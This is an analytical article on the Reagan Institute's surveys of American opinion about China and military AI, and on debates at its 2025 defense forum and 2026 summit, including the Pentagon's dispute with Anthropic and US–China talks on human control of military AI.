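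The Reagan Institute's 2023 report said that Americans "perceive China as having superiority" in cutting-edge fields including AI. On AI, 29 percent of respondents chose China and 26 percent chose the United States, while nearly half chose neither. "Americans are divided" would have been more accurate. The question also covers AI as a whole, although the two countries are close in model performance and far apart in chip production, so respondents who answered "about equal" and "US superiority" could both have been right about different parts of the field.

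The same report gave a much larger figure, 79 percent, for people worried about falling behind China in technology, particularly AI, and tied this worry to China's goal of technological supremacy by 2030. People can worry about falling behind a rival without believing the rival is ahead, so this figure is weak evidence of how Americans see the present balance.

### Chips and Chinese supplies

The 2025 survey added questions on trade in AI chips. The pollsters asked half the sample about "strictly limiting" sales of the most advanced chips to China, which 65 percent supported and 31 percent opposed. They then asked the same people which goal should come first in semiconductor trade policy. Fifty-five percent chose preventing China's military from developing advanced AI, while 36 percent chose making sure American companies could sell their technology abroad.

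Support for the restrictive side was 10 points lower when respondents had to weigh it against a commercial interest, though the two questions are not identical. Even the second question assumes that export policy can prevent the Chinese military from developing advanced AI. Respondents could not answer that controls might only slow China down, or might push it to make better chips of its own.

Anderson and colleagues linked support for controls to the belief that China is close to parity in technology. That may be right, and they could have tested it, because the same half of the sample answered the questions on AI superiority and chip sales. They did not report whether people who see China as equal or ahead are more supportive of limits. They couldn't make the same check for military AI, because the integration questions went to the other half.

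Four in five Americans said they were concerned about relying on China for rare earth minerals, which go into batteries, chips and weapons. The share rose to 84 percent when the pollsters added that nearly 70 percent of American imports of these minerals came from China. Three-quarters supported a federal program to replace Chinese networking equipment in utilities and transportation, and 56 percent supported the government taking ownership stakes in companies important to national security, such as chipmakers.

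Manufacturing is another example of how a vivid fact can affect poll answers. In 2023, 69 percent said the country needed more capacity to produce what its defense required. In 2025, the pollsters first told respondents that China could provide more than 200 ships for every American one, and 88 percent then wanted more manufacturing. Some of the 19-point increase may be a real change of opinion, but the new wording makes it impossible to say how much.

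### China as a threat, and the defense of Taiwan

The pollsters ask all respondents to name the country that poses the greatest threat to the United States, without offering a list. In 2018, 21 percent named China. The share peaked at 52 percent in November 2021 and was still 48 percent in 2025. It fell to 36 percent in the survey of November 4–12, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*.

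A 12-point drop is far too large to be sampling error. But each person names only one greatest threat, so China's share can fall even if Americans are as worried about China as before. The United States was at war with Iran by then, and the share naming Iran rose from 3 percent to 13. Something similar happened after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when Russia's share more than doubled and China's fell by 9 points, then recovered the next year.

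The institute also asks Americans what worries them most about China. In 2025, 24 percent chose its economic practices, including technology theft, and 23 percent chose its military buildup. AI was not an option, so the survey can't show how it ranks among these worries.

In 2025, 77 percent said it was important for the American military to defend Taiwan against Chinese aggression. Sixty percent supported committing US forces if China invaded, up from 48 percent a year earlier. Some of that rise may reflect a change in the question's wording from "ground troops" to "forces", which could mean ships and aircraft and so sounds like a smaller commitment. But opinion clearly did shift that year, because support also rose on questions whose wording had stayed the same, by 12 points for moving aircraft carriers and other assets into the region and by 15 points for sending more military equipment.

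Some of that support has since fallen. In 2026 about seven in ten respondents called Taiwan's defense important, and the Reagan Institute reported that support for sending Taiwan military equipment had declined. The institute's overview of the 2026 results does not mention AI, but the questionnaire covers far more than the overview.

### Falling confidence in the military

In 2018, 70 percent of Americans had a great deal of trust and confidence in the military. The share fell to 45 percent by November 2021 and stayed near that level for several years, reaching 49 percent in 2025. *Americans' Confidence in Military Slumps amid Iran War* (Gordon, 2026) reports that it fell to 41 percent in 2026, the lowest the survey has recorded. The share with a great deal of confidence that the military could win a war overseas fell from 49 percent to 39 percent. The military still ranks above every other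 institution on the list.

The institute's published AI results for 2023 and 2025 don't show whether people who distrust the military also distrust it with AI, as one might expect. In the institute's 2023 slides, 66 percent of people with a great deal of confidence in the military would encourage a friend or relative to enlist, compared with 21 percent of those with little confidence. The pollsters could make the same comparison for AI, because everyone answers the confidence question. Nationally, confidence in the military and support for military AI both rose between 2023 and 2025, but two surveys are too few to show a connection, and confidence rose only 3 points.

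Trust in technology companies may matter as much, since they build the AI that the military uses. In 2025, only 19 percent of Americans polled had a great deal of confidence in the tech industry.

### Public caution about AI, and the questions left out

Polling on AI outside the military also shows a cautious public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64 percent held this view in an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. People can hold this view and still want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, so the result is compatible with the institute's findings that 65 percent want to keep advanced AI chips from China and that a majority once favored more military spending on AI. People who think AI is moving too fast might even support limits on chip sales as a way to slow at least one country down.

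The closest match to the AP-NORC result comes from the plain version of the institute's integration question, which, like AP-NORC's question, doesn't mention a rival. In 2025, 71 percent answered either "bad idea" or "too soon to say". The comparison is loose, because AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI in general and the institute asked about its military use, and almost a year of rapid progress separates the two. Still, both results suggest that Americans usually start out cautious, and the argument about China then weakens that caution.

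The institute's AI questions in 2023 and 2025 never explained what "integration" means. The term could cover software that schedules aircraft repairs or a system that picks targets, and many people who welcome the first would reject the second. The pollsters told respondents that policy often requires human oversight but didn't ask whether the law should require it, or whether a person should have to approve each use of lethal force. They also didn't ask whether a company may restrict what the military does with its AI, the issue in the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

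The pollsters' closest question to autonomous weapons was about drones and other weapons "that can operate without human guidance". Forty percent thought the United States was ahead of China, and 18 percent thought China was ahead. The pollsters did not ask whether either country should build these weapons, or whether Washington should seek an agreement with Beijing to limit them.

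## How AI is discussed at the institute's conferences

The institute brings generals, officials and executives together twice a year, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in December and the NSIB Summit in March. There they could say who should control a weapon that can act alone, a question the pollsters never asked.

### How the December forum works

The forum has met at the Reagan Library every year since 2013, except 2020. The Reagan Foundation's *Reagan National Defense Forum* describes the guests as members of Congress, current and former officials, senior officers, executives, technologists and "thought leaders", but names no sponsors. The Washington Times' *Reagan National Defense Forum* says the newspaper is "proud to be a part of" the event, but doesn't say whether the paper pays. Without a list of sponsors, outsiders can't check whether the companies that fund the forum also supply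 its speakers.

Friday is for a reception and private policy dinners. Saturday has panels, one-on-one interviews and a keynote address, which the defense secretary gave in 2025. The Reagan Foundation's agenda for that year lists 12 panels of two to five people, each with a moderator, usually a journalist. A typical panel includes executives, the officials who buy from them and the members of Congress who approve the money.

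### The 2025 panel on AI and China

The panel on December 6, 2025, was called "Deterrence by Design: Advancing AI for Competitive Advantage Over China". Gordon Lubold of NBC News moderated. The panelists were:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering;
- Admiral Samuel Paparo, commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific;
- Stephen Ehikian, chief executive of the software company C3 AI;
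- Horacio Rozanski, chief executive of the consulting firm and defense contractor Booz Allen;
- Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir who now runs the venture capital firm 8VC.

The Reagan Foundation's transcript, *Deterrence by Design* (2025), carries a warning not to treat it as authoritative. In one passage, Ehikian seems to praise "GOTS", software the government builds for itself, while arguing for the opposite. The general arguments are clear enough, but individual words may be wrong.

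Lubold asked whether the United States had the lead in AI that people assume, and no one said it didn't. Michael pointed out that the four leading AI companies and the most advanced chips were American. He said Chinese developers had "distilled" their open models from American ones, meaning they had trained them on the American models' answers. He worried that Beijing could direct a national effort, connect its data sets faster, put more people on research and catch up in chips through Huawei.

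Rozanski was more worried about adoption. He said that more developers had built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, than on any other model, and that some Silicon Valley companies used versions of it because they were cheap. He gave no source for the developer statistic, the only one the panel offered about Chinese AI. Lonsdale expected China to struggle because AI needs new businesses to displace old ones, and local officials own many of the old ones. He gave no example, and his argument is hard to reconcile with Michael and Rozanski's fear of how fast China moves once the state makes something a priority.

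All five wanted the military to adopt AI faster, but they disagreed about what was slowing it down. Lonsdale blamed state governments, which he said were considering more than a thousand AI laws. He had wanted Congress to override such laws in the annual defense bill, though he accepted that some rules were needed to protect children and copyright owners. Michael and Rozanski also warned against state-by-state rules, which they said would weaken the companies the military relies on. None of them named a state law that had delayed a military system.

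Paparo blamed the Pentagon's purchasing, which he said used 19th-century processes to buy 21st-century technology. Ehikian said most of the work was cleaning and connecting data. He also wanted the country to admit more skilled foreigners.

Michael said the Pentagon's 3 million people used AI far less than the general public, and promised more progress in eight months than in the previous eight years. The Pentagon soon delivered on that promise, at least in access to AI, by rolling out GenAI.mil.

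Ehikian gave the most concrete example of AI in use. C3 AI was working with the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls to replace hundreds of scheduling spreadsheets with a "digital twin", a software model of the shipyard that predicts which parts to make in what order. Lubold asked when this would happen, and Ehikian said it was happening now but agreed it was a work in progress. He had no figures for time or money saved.

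Lonsdale claimed that a crewless ship 180 feet long could carry as many weapons as a destroyer more than twice its length. He also said new companies could make many things 10 to 100 times more cheaply than traditional contractors. He offered no cost data for either claim. He mentioned that one of his firm's companies would announce a ship deal later that day.

The panelists came closest to a real dispute when they discussed computing power. Rozanski said the idea of beating China by slowing it down "has proven to be not true." He didn't mention export controls, the main American policy for slowing Chinese AI. Michael counted advanced chips among America's advantages and hoped that Huawei would not catch up too quickly. Epoch AI's later estimates of Huawei's output suggest that the chip gap has lasted, though they can't show how much of it is due to the controls. Nobody on the panel discussed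 whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China.

### Human control at machine speed

Paparo was the only panelist to offer rules for human control. He said commanders should not send a person to do what a machine can do, and should not "lose human agency over the offensive operations." He also said they should rely more on machines for more defensive tasks.

He also said America's potential adversaries had no guardrails, and Americans should not hold back just because they had "got the vapors over something in the future". He wanted human accountability, so that commanders could use all of AI's power and take responsibility if something went wrong. He said the military would have to accept more legal risk to reduce the physical risk to its troops.

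Paparo wanted both agency, meaning that a person decides before an attack, and accountability, which may mean only that somebody answers for it afterward. Lubold didn't ask which safeguard should take priority when there is no time for a human decision.

That problem was already close in cyber operations. Rozanski predicted that in 2026 AI agents would attack networks with essentially no human approving each action ("in the loop") or watching and able to intervene ("on the loop"). He said defenses would need AI too because people cannot act at that speed. Lonsdale said, without describing any test, that agents were already much better hackers than people and that friends of his could break into almost anything.

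Automated defense fits Paparo's rules, but an automated counterattack would not unless "human agency" can mean approving a whole operation in advance. The panel didn't discuss where that line should be.

Lubold pressed Paparo on Replicator, a Biden-era program that was supposed to supply his command with hundreds of autonomous drones. Paparo said it was "alive" under a new name and that his forces were training with it, but he didn't say how many drones he had. The Pentagon's ambitions have grown since. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed a command for autonomous warfare about two months earlier.

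### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

During the 2025 panel, Lubold asked whether Silicon Valley was still reluctant to work on national security. Lonsdale said this was no longer such a big concern, and Rozanski and Ehikian agreed. Less than three months later, the Pentagon was in open conflict with a leading American AI developer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* that Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could stop military suppliers from working with the company. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain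 risk'* that the Pentagon more often applies that label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could make military operations fail. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and ethics, and said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. On September 25 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, finding the designation reasonable and rejecting the claim of retaliation (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The ruling upholds Hegseth's power to act on that risk but doesn't establish how likely it is.

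Some of the opposition came from people who work in defense. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026), a letter to the leaders of the armed services committees, figures from national security, business and technology expressed "serious concern". Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that after the ruling, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors".

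The Pentagon had shifted 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September 10, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported the next day that the Pentagon expected to finish by October. The previous December, Michael had called the leading American AI companies "crown jewels" and said it was critical to support them.

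### The March 2026 summit

The institute held the NSIB Summit on March 12, two weeks after Trump's order. Two days earlier, another Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had held an event on the military's access to AI. CNAS's notice for the event, *The Pentagon and Silicon Valley* (2026), cited the standoff with Anthropic. The Reagan Institute did not devote a session to the dispute. Its session summaries don't name Anthropic, but they cover only the main ideas, so a speaker may have mentioned the company. The institute's report card, published the day before the summit, still counted Anthropic's Pentagon contract as progress.

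Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, came closest to the subject. He warned that the best companies would refuse to work with a government that was too heavy-handed, and wanted Congress to set clear standards for where the military may use AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, agreed that Congress needed to write a framework for AI, but stressed export controls to stay ahead of China. Gallego's proposal bears directly on the Anthropic dispute, because Congress would make the decision instead of the company or the defense secretary.

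Officials at the session on AI and quantum technology were more dismissive. When the moderator, Will Knight of WIRED, asked about the ethics of using AI in combat, the Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, answered that the security interests of the United States and its partners outweighed "the noise". Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, wanted faster adoption but expected more debate about regulating autonomous weapons. Rich Goldberg of the Defense Technology Alliance said the government should argue for responsible development confidently enough to convince skeptics, though the panel included none.

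McGuire also wanted to keep the largest possible technological gap with China and saw risks in sharing models openly. But Rozanski's point about Qwen suggests that if American companies don't share their models openly, developers may build on free Chinese ones instead. The summary doesn't mention this trade-off.

All the speakers on the cyber panel thought the United States was failing to meet the threat. Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, feared that AI agents could repeat an attack across the power grid at machine scale. He called Trump's cyber strategy a list of goals rather than a plan for fighting. Joe Lin, chief executive of the cyber company Twenty, wanted to replace handmade cyber operations with industrial production. Matt Tait of MANTECH argued that cyber operations are too slow without AI, which is itself too fragile without good cyber defenses.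 The panel summary includes nothing on how to stop an automated attack from spreading beyond its target.

Speakers differed more sharply on immigration. Gallego said that the United States was expelling highly trained researchers whom China then recruited, and that cuts to university funding were weakening basic science. Banks was cautiously optimistic, citing Washington's growing attention to innovation. Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI, said that only a few hundred people in the world could do breakthrough work on the most advanced AI, so American companies had to recruit globally. Thornberry made a similar case for cyber specialists. Skilled immigration had more support on stage than in that year's report card, which had no recommendation on it.

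Baker was also one of the few speakers to mention AI's limits, saying that the national security workforce could not yet use it for every function. Oleg Rogynskyy of the drone company UFORCE said that fully autonomous assaults on trenches were already happening in Ukraine. Bob Simmons of Boeing cautioned that a military can win an engagement and still lose the war. Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, criticized the institute's own report card, calling its grade for clear government demand too generous.

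### Trump's speech and the talks with Xi

On December 4, 2026, Trump became the first sitting president to address the Reagan National Defense Forum. He pressed for a $1.5 trillion defense budget and said China was engaged in the "largest and most consequential defense build-up in modern times", according to The Korea Times' *Trump pushes for approval of $1.5 trillion defense budget to counter China* (2026). He also said he had a "great relationship" with Xi Jinping.

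Trump also applied "peace through strength" to AI. He said chips would power the race and whoever won it was "going to win before the year is done", when the year had less than four weeks left. He didn't explain what winning would mean. AI seems to have been a small part of the speech, because the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump uses Reagan Library speech to defend a foreign policy* (2026), concentrated on Iran, tariffs, immigration and his legacy. Hegseth defended the same budget on Saturday, according to EconoTimes' *Hegseth Presses Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget at Reagan Forum* (2026).

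Only weeks earlier, Trump had discussed limits on AI with Xi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's Asia trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

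A government can race for an advantage and still negotiate limits, as Reagan did with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons, but a race won within weeks leaves little time to negotiate. The agreement also conflicts with much of what speakers had said at the institute's conferences. If it requires a human to take part in every military decision made with AI, it would prohibit the automated cyber defenses that Rozanski wanted. If setting up such a system in advance counts as taking part, the agreement would allow almost anything. Without a text, nobody can tell which reading the two leaders intended.

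### Who gets to speak

The table counts speakers at both events by the jobs listed on the forum's agenda and in the Reagan Institute's *2026 National Security Innovation Base Summit* (2026). It leaves out moderators and hosts.

| Listed role | Forum, December 2025 | Summit, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 13 | 17 |
| Members of Congress | 13 | 9 |
| Serving officials and officers, including allies | 16 | 7 |
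| Former officials, officers and lawmakers | 4 | 7 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 41 |

The table probably understates the role of business. It lists Eric Fanning, for example, as a former Army secretary, but he also heads the aerospace industry's trade association.

Neither list includes anyone identified as an AI safety researcher, an arms control advocate or a representative of a human rights group. None of the companies that build the most advanced models had a speaker at the 2025 forum, and only OpenAI had one at the summit. Most of the executives who discussed AI sold products built with it or invested in companies that did, so they had more reason to talk about adoption than about how the underlying models fail.

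Seven of the 13 members of Congress at the 2025 forum were Republicans and six were Democrats. The audience hears different views on budgets, immigration and the president, but much less disagreement about whether the military should adopt AI quickly. Ehikian said he was surprised to hear that morning that public sentiment about AI was negative, and suggested that people find new things scary. The institute's own poll had just found similar caution about military AI.

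The institute chooses the speakers and topics at its conferences, though it is not responsible for every opinion expressed there. The title of the 2025 panel presupposed that the military should advance AI to gain an advantage over China. In its announcement of the 2026 summit, the Reagan Institute (2026) wrote of turning innovation into operational advantage "at the speed required to deter and win". Speakers can easily disagree within that framing about how to go faster, but someone who thinks a particular use of AI should wait, or should never happen, would first have to challenge the premise of the session.
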